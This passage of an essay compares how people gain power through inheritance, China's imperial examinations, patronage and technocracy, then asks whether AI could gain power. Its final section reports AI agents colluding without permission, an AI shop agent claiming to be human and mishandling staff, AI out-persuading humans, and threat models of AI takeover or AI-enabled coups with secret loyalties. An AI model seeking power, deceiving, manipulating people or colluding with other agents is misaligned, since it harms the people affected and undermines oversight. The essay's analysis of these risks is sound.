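Ottinger and Voigtländer suggest that parliaments protected north-western Europe from increasingly inbred kings. If so, they would also have limited what an exceptionally able king could achieve. A state with strong institutions therefore has less to lose from selecting leaders for height, charm or family, at least in the case of the head of state.

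### The intelligence of American presidents

No set of comparable IQ test results exists for American presidents, so in 2006 Simonton estimated scores for all 42 men from George Washington to George W. Bush by combining three measures. The psychologist Catharine Cox had estimated the IQs of eight of them in 1926 from accounts of what they had achieved when young. Simonton had earlier calculated "intellectual brilliance" scores for 39 of them from the ratings of people who read personality descriptions with the names removed. People who had studied the lives of 32 of them had also rated their openness to experience. Simonton then used the statistical relationships between the three measures to estimate the missing values.

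The resulting IQs therefore summarize what biographers wrote. They may rank the presidents roughly correctly, but a difference of a few points between two presidents means nothing. They also have the same weakness as Woods's grades, because a biographer who admires a presidency may describe the president as brilliant.

Simonton found that historians' ratings of a president's performance rise with his brilliance, as Antonakis and colleagues report. However, admiration for a president can influence both his brilliance score and his performance rating. Simonton's finding that the most brilliant presidents won by the narrowest margins is safer in this respect, because the margins are a matter of record.

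But 42 presidents is a small sample, and a handful of close elections could produce the pattern. Simonton's estimates also cover only winners. If brilliance puts voters off, the clearest evidence would be among the brilliant candidates who lost.

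## Examinations and technocracy as ways to give power to the able

In the monarchies that Ottinger and Voigtländer studied, a state got an able ruler only by luck. One remedy is to give power to people who have proved their ability in an examination. China chose officials this way for about 1,300 years, but emperors still inherited the throne or seized it.

### How the imperial examination worked

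The examination system, or *keju*, began around the end of the sixth century. It became the main route into government under the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) and lasted until 1905. The table shows its three levels under the last dynasty, the Qing. The pass rates come from HKU Business School's *Beyond the Butterfly Effect*, a summary of research at the University of Hong Kong, and most of the other details come from Bai and Jia's *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* (2015).

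| Level | How often | Pass rate | What successful candidates gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefecture | Twice every three years | 1–1.5% | Entry to the gentry, and freedom from taxes and corporal punishment |
| Province | Every three years | 6% | Eligibility for lower offices |
| Capital | Every three years, with a final ranking in the palace | 17.7% | Usually a middle or high government post |

Multiplying these rates shows that about 16 candidates in 100,000 passed all three levels. At least two million men registered for each prefectural round, which had about 30,000 places. They could try as often as they liked.

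The state fixed the number of passes in advance. Most counties had a quota of 8, 12, 15 or 20, depending on their administrative rank, and each prefecture had some extra places. The quotas hardly changed between 1724 and 1905 except during and after a civil war in the 1850s and 1860s, so a man's chances depended a good deal on where he lived. Emperors also used quotas to spread offices across the country. According to Wang and Yang's *The Political Economy of China's Imperial Examination System*, after all 51 successful candidates in 1397 came from the south, the emperor executed several officials and personally picked another 61, all from the north.

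Candidates wrote essays on Confucian classics, and in later centuries the essays had to follow a rigid eight-section form. This rewarded memory, writing skill and years of diligence, but the syllabus included no science or engineering and little about running a district. Wang and Yang argue that a narrow syllabus had a political advantage, because a test of practical statecraft would have favoured the sons of officials, who learned it at home. A reform in 1712 evened out pass rates between provinces. *The Short- and Long-Run Effects of Affirmative Action* reports that more candidates from under-represented provinces then won posts and performed no worse in them, which suggests that exam marks were only a rough guide to who would make a good official.

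The government worked hard to keep the exam fair. Clerks copied out the essays so that examiners couldn't recognise anyone's handwriting, and in 1781 the emperor executed 56 officials in Gansu province for selling degrees. But women couldn't enter, and Bai and Jia cite an estimate that a family needed about 1.5 acres of land to support one candidate. Only 30–40% of households had that much.

### Able officials under a hereditary emperor

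In China, examinations gradually broke great families' hold on high office. Wang and Yang collected records of more than 2,000 ministers. The share who had entered government through an examination rose from almost none before the sixth century to over 80% under the Ming. Before the thirteenth century, about 49% of ministers had at least one son in office. After the sixteenth, 5.6% did, though gaps in the records may account for some of the fall.

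Wang and Yang use selectorate theory to explain who gained from this. The exam greatly enlarged the group from which the emperor could choose his ministers, so each minister became easier to replace and more dependent on him.

In data on 4,119 rulers in 112 states, Wang and Yang find that those who held at least one examination reigned 4.8 years longer than those who held none. They find about the same advantage for European rulers who called a parliament. Part of both gaps exists because rulers who reigned longer had more chances to hold an exam or call a parliament.

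Even an official who rose by examination to the second-highest position in the empire could be killed on the emperor's orders. *Noble No More* (Chen, Fan and Huang, 2023) follows the careers of 5,353 officials between 265 and 1644. As the exam brought in more commoners, members of the elite became more exposed to purges outside the law and lived shorter lives. Chen, Fan and Huang argue that the nobility had checked the emperor's power and that nobody took over this role.

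The economist Yasheng Huang, in *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023), treats the exam as a means of political control. Ambitious men spent their youth studying the same Confucian texts and then competed to work for the state. According to The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, this left China without an independent intelligentsia or rival centres of power. Pei (2024), also reviewing the book, writes that Huang sees the exam as the main support of Chinese autocracy. Huang and Yang (2022), in *A Longevity Mechanism of Chinese Absolutism*, write that stability came with institutions that hardly changed.

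Huang's argument fits the evidence on ministers, but China differed from Europe in many ways besides its examinations, so comparing the two can't show how much of the difference the exam caused. The exam's sudden end provides a better test.

### What happened when the exam ended

In September 1905, shortly after Japan's victory over Russia, the Qing court abolished the civil service exam to make way for modern schools. Six years later a revolution ended the dynasty. Bai and Jia compared 262 prefectures to test whether abolishing the exam contributed to the revolution. If it did, revolutionaries should have become more common after 1905 mainly in prefectures with many exam places per head, where more people had lost a realistic hope of rising.

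Researchers used the membership lists of revolutionary groups to trace 1,277 people who joined between 1900 and 1906. After China abolished its civil service exams in September 1905, a prefecture with twice as many exam places per head as another was about 7.7 percentage points more likely to produce a revolutionary in a given year, compared with an average chance of 16%. Before the abolition, the number of places per head made no difference. It also had no relation to where the Boxer Rebellion of 1899–1901 took place, so prefectures with more places were not simply more rebellious. In 1911, early uprisings were about 5 points more likely in prefectures with twice as many places per head, compared with an average chance of 15%.

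The evidence that abolishing the exam pushed people towards revolution is fairly strong, but it doesn't show that the dynasty would otherwise have survived, and the lists cover very few activists. The published version (2016) concludes that would-be members of the elite lost the most, because they had spent years preparing for an exam that no longer existed. *The Making of Bad Gentry* (2022) finds that abolition also removed a check on local notables, who had risked losing their chance of promotion if they were corrupt. Protests against them then increased most where that chance had been greatest.

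The exam also seems to have had lasting effects on education. Chen, Kung and Ma (2020), in *Long Live Keju!*, compared 278 prefectures by how many men had passed the highest level between about 1368 and 1905. Prefectures with twice as many of these men per 10,000 people averaged 8.5% more years of schooling in 2010, or about nine months more where the average is nine years.

Rich areas might have produced both more graduates and better schools. To separate the effect of past graduates from that of wealth, the researchers used each prefecture's distance by river from forests of pine and bamboo, the raw materials for ink and paper. Being close to these forests made books cheaper and shouldn't otherwise affect schooling today. Parents in places with many past graduates still care more about education and spend more time on homework with their children. *Understanding the long-term effects of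 Keju* (Li and Wang, 2022) finds that people in the same places are less likely to start businesses.

### Merit and patronage

The usual alternative to examinations was patronage, in which officials owed their posts to a powerful acquaintance. Xu (2018), in *The Costs of Patronage*, studied the governors of British colonies between 1854 and 1966. Ministers in London changed often, so a governor might be connected to his superior one year and not the next. Under patronage, while governors were connected, they got better-paid colonies, granted more tax exemptions, raised less revenue and invested less. These differences disappeared after Britain abolished patronage appointments.

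Xu compared the same governor with and without a connection, so low ability can't fully explain the poor results. Governors with a protector apparently had less reason to work hard. The damage may also have lasted, since *The colonial origins of fiscal capacity* (Xu 2019) finds that countries that had more patronage governors raise less tax today.

Patronage can also lower the ability of public employees. In Brazil, Emanuele Colonnelli, Mounu Prem and Edoardo Teso (2020) compared supporters of candidates who narrowly won local elections with supporters of narrow losers. The winners' supporters were much more likely to get public jobs, and political hiring brought in less competent people.

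Examinations don't always improve government. The Pendleton Act of 1883 required them for some American federal jobs. Abhay Aneja and Guo Xu (2024) found that reformed post offices made fewer delivery errors, especially in election years, when new politicians would otherwise have replaced the staff. But Diana Moreira and Santiago Pérez (2024) found that customs offices covered by the act didn't collect revenue more cheaply, even though they hired people with better backgrounds, partly because politicians created more jobs that were exempt from the exam.

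In modern China, merit and connections together help officials rise. *Political Selection in China* (Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim, 2015) studies the careers of provincial leaders from 1993 to 2009. Strong economic results helped a leader's promotion mainly if he also had connections with top politicians, and connections did little for a leader with poor results. The paper suggests that connections make a junior official loyal, so a senior one can promote him for his ability without fearing that he will take over. This would ease the conflict between loyalty and competence that Egorov and Sonin describe in dictatorships.

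*Does Performance Matter?* (Landry, Lü and Duan 2018) proposes that results count for more in the promotion of lower officials, because they are no threat to the leadership. An able outsider might therefore rise quickly at the county level but get stuck at the provincial level.

China still has a famous examination, the *gaokao*, but it selects students for university. *The Highest Exam* (2025), by Ruixue Jia and Hongbin Li, describes Chinese schooling as a "centralized, hierarchical tournament" ending in that exam, according to a summary by Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy. A high score opens the way to the economic and political elite, though rising from a first post to real power still takes many promotions.

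Ren (2026) begins his review of the book with the rebel Chen Sheng, who asked two thousand years ago, "Are kings, dukes, generals, and ministers born to their station?" The imperial examination later let people become ministers without being born to the rank, but kings still got their position by birth or force.

### Technocrats who governed

A *technocrat* is someone who holds power because of their expertise. In each of the following cases, someone else put a technocrat in charge of a government.

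Singapore's government sends outstanding school-leavers to leading universities in return for years of public service, and the People's Action Party, which has ruled since 1959, recruits many ministers from among them. Lee Hsien Loong, prime minister from 2004 to 2024, studied mathematics at Cambridge on such a scholarship, but he was also the son of the first prime minister. His successor, Lawrence Wong, also held a scholarship but had no such family tie. The party decides which scholars may stand for it, but voters can reject them, as they did in 2011 when the foreign minister George Yeo, another scholarship holder, lost his seat.

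All nine men who took office in 2002 on the Standing Committee of China's Politburo, the country's highest decision-making body, had trained as engineers or scientists. They began to rise in the 1980s, when Deng Xiaoping and other veterans of the revolution chose them to bring in younger, better-educated officials. A technical degree made a man eligible, but millions had one, and the party's leaders decided who advanced. The leaders also replaced the nine, mostly through retirement, and by 2012 engineers were a minority on the committee.

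Italy has had several prime ministers who had never been elected to parliament. The president appoints the prime minister, who then needs a vote of confidence from parliament. In November 2011, during a debt crisis, President Giorgio Napolitano chose the economist Mario Monti. Monti resigned after Silvio Berlusconi's party withdrew its support in December 2012, and the alliance he led in the next election won about 10% of the vote. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, took office in February 2021 with the backing of nearly every large party. He resigned in July 2022 when three of them refused to support him in a confidence vote.

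Monti and Draghi were useful to the parties because, as outsiders, they could take the blame for unpopular decisions. Their expertise gave them a claim to office in an emergency, but neither had a following of his own in parliament, so when the parties began to think about the next election, they could remove both men.

### Michael Young's objection

The British sociologist Michael Young popularised the word "meritocracy" in *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958), a satire he meant as a warning. Its narrator, a complacent scholar of the 2030s, describes a Britain that ranks everyone by intelligence plus effort.

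Young argues that meritocracy harms the people it leaves behind. When birth decided who ruled, a clever miner could stay a miner, lead his union and truthfully tell his colleagues that their bosses were no better than they were. In the meritocracy, schools move the miner's clever children into the elite. Those who remain lose their natural leaders and have no excuse for their position. The winners think they deserve everything they have, and start to arrange the same advantages for their own children. Young's story ends with a revolt in which the narrator is killed.

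China's examinations produced some of the resentment that Young feared in his satire. Hong Xiuquan failed the prefectural exam four times before he led the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in the 1850s and 1860s that is thought to have killed more than 20 million people. Nicholas Kuipers (2023) found that applicants who failed Indonesia's civil service exam had less faith in the selection process and identified less with the nation.

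Bai and Jia's results suggest the opposite, since the places that offered the most chances turned to revolution only after the exam ended. An exam may calm people who still expect to pass but embitter those who have given up. Contrary to Young's prediction, China's ministers also found it harder over time to hand down their position. Among men who passed the highest exam, however, an official's son was still about 55% more likely than others to come in the top three.

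In a 2001 *Guardian* article, Young wrote that it made sense to appoint individuals to jobs on merit, but that the danger came when people with one kind of merit became a social class with no room for others. This objection applies to an examination for customs officers or colonial governors only if passing it also determines who is respected, whose children do well and who has a say in how the country is run.

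## Which of these advantages an AI could have or do without

Michael Young feared a society in which the most intelligent people rule. Some AI researchers have a related fear, that machines far more intelligent than people will end up in control of them. One common reply draws on the evidence about human leaders:

1. The most intelligent people do not rule.
2. Power must therefore come mainly from something other than intelligence.
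3. An AI that surpassed people only in intelligence would lack this other thing.
4. Such an AI would therefore not gain control.

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman made a version of this argument in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), citing the army test scores of Swedish men in different occupations.

| Occupation | Cognitive score (SD above average) | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
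|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Heads of companies with 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |

The people in charge scored lower than the professionals but earned more. Barak and Edelman think an AI's main advantage over people would be processing information quickly, which IQ tests roughly measure in humans. They argue that if that skill were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about 3 standard deviations above average.

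In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI, argues that power comes from the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. On this view, the American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept his government as legitimate. Patel doesn't go as far as the fourth step. He accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives, but says training AI to write software does little to produce them.

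### Two meanings of intelligence

Patel's essay began with a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel decided that he had defined intelligence as power, and that by that definition Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived.

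But an ability is different from a record of success. In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Stalin achieved his goals in one country, from one starting position and with some luck. To compare his intelligence with a physicist's under this definition, a researcher would have to give both the same resources in many different situations. Nobody can do this with people, so observers judge the ability by the results, which brings back Patel's problem.

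Some people argue that an AI superior only in intelligence need not gain power, since the most intelligent people don't rule. This argument seems to work only because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. If the word means what IQ tests measure, the most intelligent people clearly don't rule, but "superior only in intelligence" describes no current AI, because chatbots also learn from speeches, sales pitches and negotiations. If it means the ability to achieve goals, an AI that surpassed everyone at it would by definition be good at gaining power whenever its goals required it.

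*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, an online essay, takes a position between these two. It treats much of charm as social intelligence, but says that some power doesn't lie in a person's abilities. A billionaire can move money because banks recognise his signature, and a rightful king rules because others accept him. The essay calls this "keyholder" power and compares intelligence to hacking, a way of getting access that nobody granted. It adds that people with power find it much easier to gain more, and that no individual seems to have suddenly gained great power by intelligence alone.

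### A trait can be insufficient without being useless

The most intelligent people don't rule, but very able people reach the top far more often than others. Hardly any trait could meet Barak and Edelman's standard. In the bell-curve model used earlier, the holders of a post that one person in 1,000 reaches would average 3 SD above the mean only if ability and success correlated at about 0.9, which would leave almost no room for family, allies or luck.

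From the evidence, reaching the top seems to be linked slightly more closely to this kind of intelligence than to height, contrary to Patel's suggestion that height may be more closely related to extreme power. Patel also says that physicists don't run the world, although Angela Merkel, who trained as one, governed Germany for 16 years.

A made-up example shows how a very useful trait can look useless. Suppose that reaching the top takes intelligence, charm and ambition, each at a level that one person in 100 has, and that the three are unrelated. In a country of ten million, 100,000 people are intelligent enough, but only ten have all three. Anyone who studies the other 99,990 will conclude that intelligence doesn't bring power, even though no one reaches the top without it.

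Few people have all three traits because chance decides each trait separately for each person. A developer who put all three into one AI system could run as many copies as the available computers allowed. A reply to Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum makes this point with a hypothetical AI that has a great physicist's understanding, a politician's social intuition and thousands of cooperating copies.

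Patel's own evidence supports the reply. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that IQ is only modestly related to individual income but strongly related to national success, because smarter societies cooperate and save more. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Thousands of copies of one AI are more like a country of capable people than like a single inventor.

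Barak and Edelman have a better argument that doesn't depend on test scores. Elaborate weather models beat simple ones for some days ahead, but beyond that neither can do better than a rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman expect the same in business and politics, where many people react to one another, so an AI that could think much further ahead than a person would gain little from it. A board could check an AI adviser's proposal to sell a product at a loss by watching the product's market share, but it would have to trust an AI chief executive blindly if nobody could explain the strategy. A power-seeking AI would also have to beat people using AI tools of their own.

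The evidence on rulers supports part of this, since economists can rarely tell which leaders were good for growth, even with decades of data. But few people have gained power by planning decades ahead. Svolik describes dictators who gain it in small steps and soon find out whether each one has worked. Barak and Edelman expect AI to be best at this kind of task, where the result is quick and easy to judge.

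### Persuasion

Persuasion is the most obvious political skill for an AI to copy. Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence helps much with it, since an adult is far cleverer than a dog or a child but still finds it hard to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed people's views, compared with a non-political chat.

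| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, and the best of them won up to £1,000. Even so, none of the 275 people whose results the researchers estimated individually did better than the AI average. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

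The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote and how fast. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to replies of human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

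An AI might do no better than a good human speaker at giving a speech, because a speech reaches everyone in the hall at the speed of talking. But most of the charismatic tactics that managers can learn in training are ways of using words, which a language model can copy. An AI could also talk to every voter separately, which no candidate has time to do.

In September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on the participants who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations disappeared within five months. One conversation therefore wins few lasting supporters, and nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate. The participants were also paid to take part in the conversation, unlike most voters.

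Adam Elkus gives a more general reason for doubt in his 2023 New Atlantis essay, *AI Can’t Beat Stupid*. He argues that stories about AI taking over ignore what the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called friction. Most of it comes from other people, who lie, misunderstand instructions and change their behaviour once they notice someone trying to control them. Uber and Lyft drivers, for example, were managed by software and worked together to trick it into raising fares. Elkus also cites Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which went badly partly because informants and officers told him what he wanted to hear.

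But Putin still rules Russia, so friction can ruin a powerful person's plans without removing his power. There is also little sign so far that people can adapt to an AI's arguments. Practice sessions didn't significantly improve the debaters' results, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention earlier research in which labelling a message as AI-generated didn't make it less persuasive. Online platforms may protect people better than their own scepticism does, because platforms can demand proof of identity and keep an AI from reaching people at all.

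### Faces, ambition and persistence

An AI has no face, but software can give it one. Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid reported in 2022 that people couldn't tell computer-generated faces from photographs and rated the generated ones slightly more trustworthy. In Todorov's study of congressional elections, looking competent predicted who won, but looking trustworthy didn't. Software could presumably produce a competent-looking face as easily as a trustworthy-looking one.

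Ambition is harder to classify because it is a goal, not a skill. Barak and Edelman argue that an AI trained on short tasks has no reason to develop long-term goals. Their example is GPT-3, an early language model trained to predict the next word. If it had aimed for the highest total score over a whole text, it could have written "blah" again and again, because after about ten repetitions the next one is easy to predict. It didn't, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

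Their argument is weaker for newer systems. They wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for reaching a goal, had seen little success outside games and other simple settings. AI companies now routinely use it to train systems for long tasks such as writing software. An AI also doesn't need to develop ambition on its own, because a user can give it a long-term goal in one sentence.

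### Putting an AI in charge of a shop

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had an AI called Claudius run a small shop in its San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius at first lost money, gave large discounts to staff who pressed for them and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. It did much better, and rarely had a week with a loss, after it got newer models, better tools and a rule that it must check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

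Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss called Seymour Cash, which sent it sales targets and slogans such as "Build the empire." Claudius then gave about 80% fewer discounts. But Cash lacked discipline itself. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Some nights the two exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

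Anthropic's partner in the project, the startup Andon Labs, then opened a real shop. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the startup took a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card. Luna chose the stock, advertised for staff and interviewed applicants by video call. It hired two people but failed to schedule anyone for the opening day, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026).

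After four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relies on reporting by the *New York Times*. Luna had approved every request for time off, even when that left the shop with no staff, and had answered 27 late arrivals with messages such as "no worries". It also posted an employee's salary in a public channel. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the policy it had written, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. The shop had no customers, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a September post about an SFGate report.

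The losses don't show how much worse Luna is than a person at running a shop. The founders told reporters they didn't expect to make money, many new boutiques fail, and nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a better start at a Stockholm café run by another agent, Mona, though the novelty of an AI manager may attract customers at first.

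The mistakes Luna and Claudius made are more informative than their losses. They could research products, set prices and write pleasant messages, but they gave in to almost any request and forgot their own rules. In human terms, they were very agreeable and not very conscientious, and of these two traits only conscientiousness is clearly linked with becoming a leader. Anthropic suspects that the models gave in because it had trained them to be helpful. If so, the weakness may not last, because companies that want AI to run shops will want models that can refuse requests for discounts.

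### Money, reputation and allies

An AI could acquire some of the advantages that people inherit or build up. An agent that can trade, for example, could in principle make a fortune. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents represented staff in an online market, where they listed items, made offers and closed sales without asking for approval. In one of the market's four versions, people then exchanged the actual goods.

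Keeping a fortune is harder for an AI, because the accounts belong to somebody else. When an employee of Luna, an AI, forgot her credit card and asked for a small advance on her pay, Luna offered to send the money through a payment app on which it had no account. A cryptocurrency wallet is an exception, because whoever has the key can use it, and its owner doesn't need to be a legal person.

Reputation might work differently for an AI than for a person. Every copy of a model shares its name, so one copy's success or scandal would affect how much people trust the others. Early success tends to bring more success, so a model with a slightly better record at the start could end up handling far more of people's affairs than its rivals.

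An AI can also have human allies. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. The users were not trying to help an AI keep its place, but their protests kept the model in OpenAI's chatbot for about six months, until OpenAI retired it. Other AIs can be allies too, since AI agents have worked together without permission on several occasions.

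### Office and legal standing

Other advantages exist only as long as people grant them. Luna, an AI, manages a shop's staff, but Andon Labs signed the lease, employs the workers and guarantees their pay. Luna can't own the shop or sign a contract in its own name, so it has no legal authority over the business.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included Diella, a virtual "minister" responsible for public procurement. The opposition called this unconstitutional. A presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running Diella, so he could take back any power the title gave the AI.

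Claudius's shop had a comic version of the same problem. During a vote on a name for the AI boss, a member of staff falsely claimed that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. The people running the experiment controlled the computers, so they were able to give the post back to Seymour Cash.

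An AI's owner can switch it off, but this limits the AI's power only as long as the owner can manage without it. Under Magee and Galinsky's definition, power depends on which side needs the other more. Suppose a bank lets an AI approve its loans, set its prices and answer its customers, and over ten years dismisses the people who used to do this. The bank still has the legal right to withdraw the AI's access, but it may go out of business if it does. The AI would then have a good deal of power without any change in its legal standing. A second supplier with a similar system would restore the bank's advantage.

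### Stronger human rulers

People who already have power may gain more from AI than any AI does. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen with persuasion. Governments, large companies and rich campaigns could afford the best systems and use them in place of professional persuaders. Or, if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the systems could decide which positions the systems will argue for. But cheap persuasion might also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

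Patel expects a similar result in business, with automated firms outcompeting others in the normal way, without any single AI outthinking everybody. An automated firm still has owners, at least at first, and if it grows very large, its profits will make them very rich.

AI could also remove rulers' need for people to carry out their orders, which has long limited their power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that a small group could use AI to seize power. Soldiers and officials may refuse to join a plot or may leak it, but AI systems that did the same work might obey one person. The three researchers worry about systems that are openly loyal to a head of state or company, about secret loyalties that someone builds in during training, and about a few people having sole access to much stronger tools for hacking, weapons design and strategy. In the terms of selectorate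 theory, the winning coalition could shrink to almost no one.

No government has replaced its army or police with machines, and robots still need people to build, supply and repair them. A ruler who did replace his generals would depend on the AI instead, and on whoever had trained it. A highly capable AI with goals of its own would be as dangerous to him as the able ministers whom dictators avoid in Egorov and Sonin's model. By then he would also have dismissed the soldiers who could have helped him remove it.
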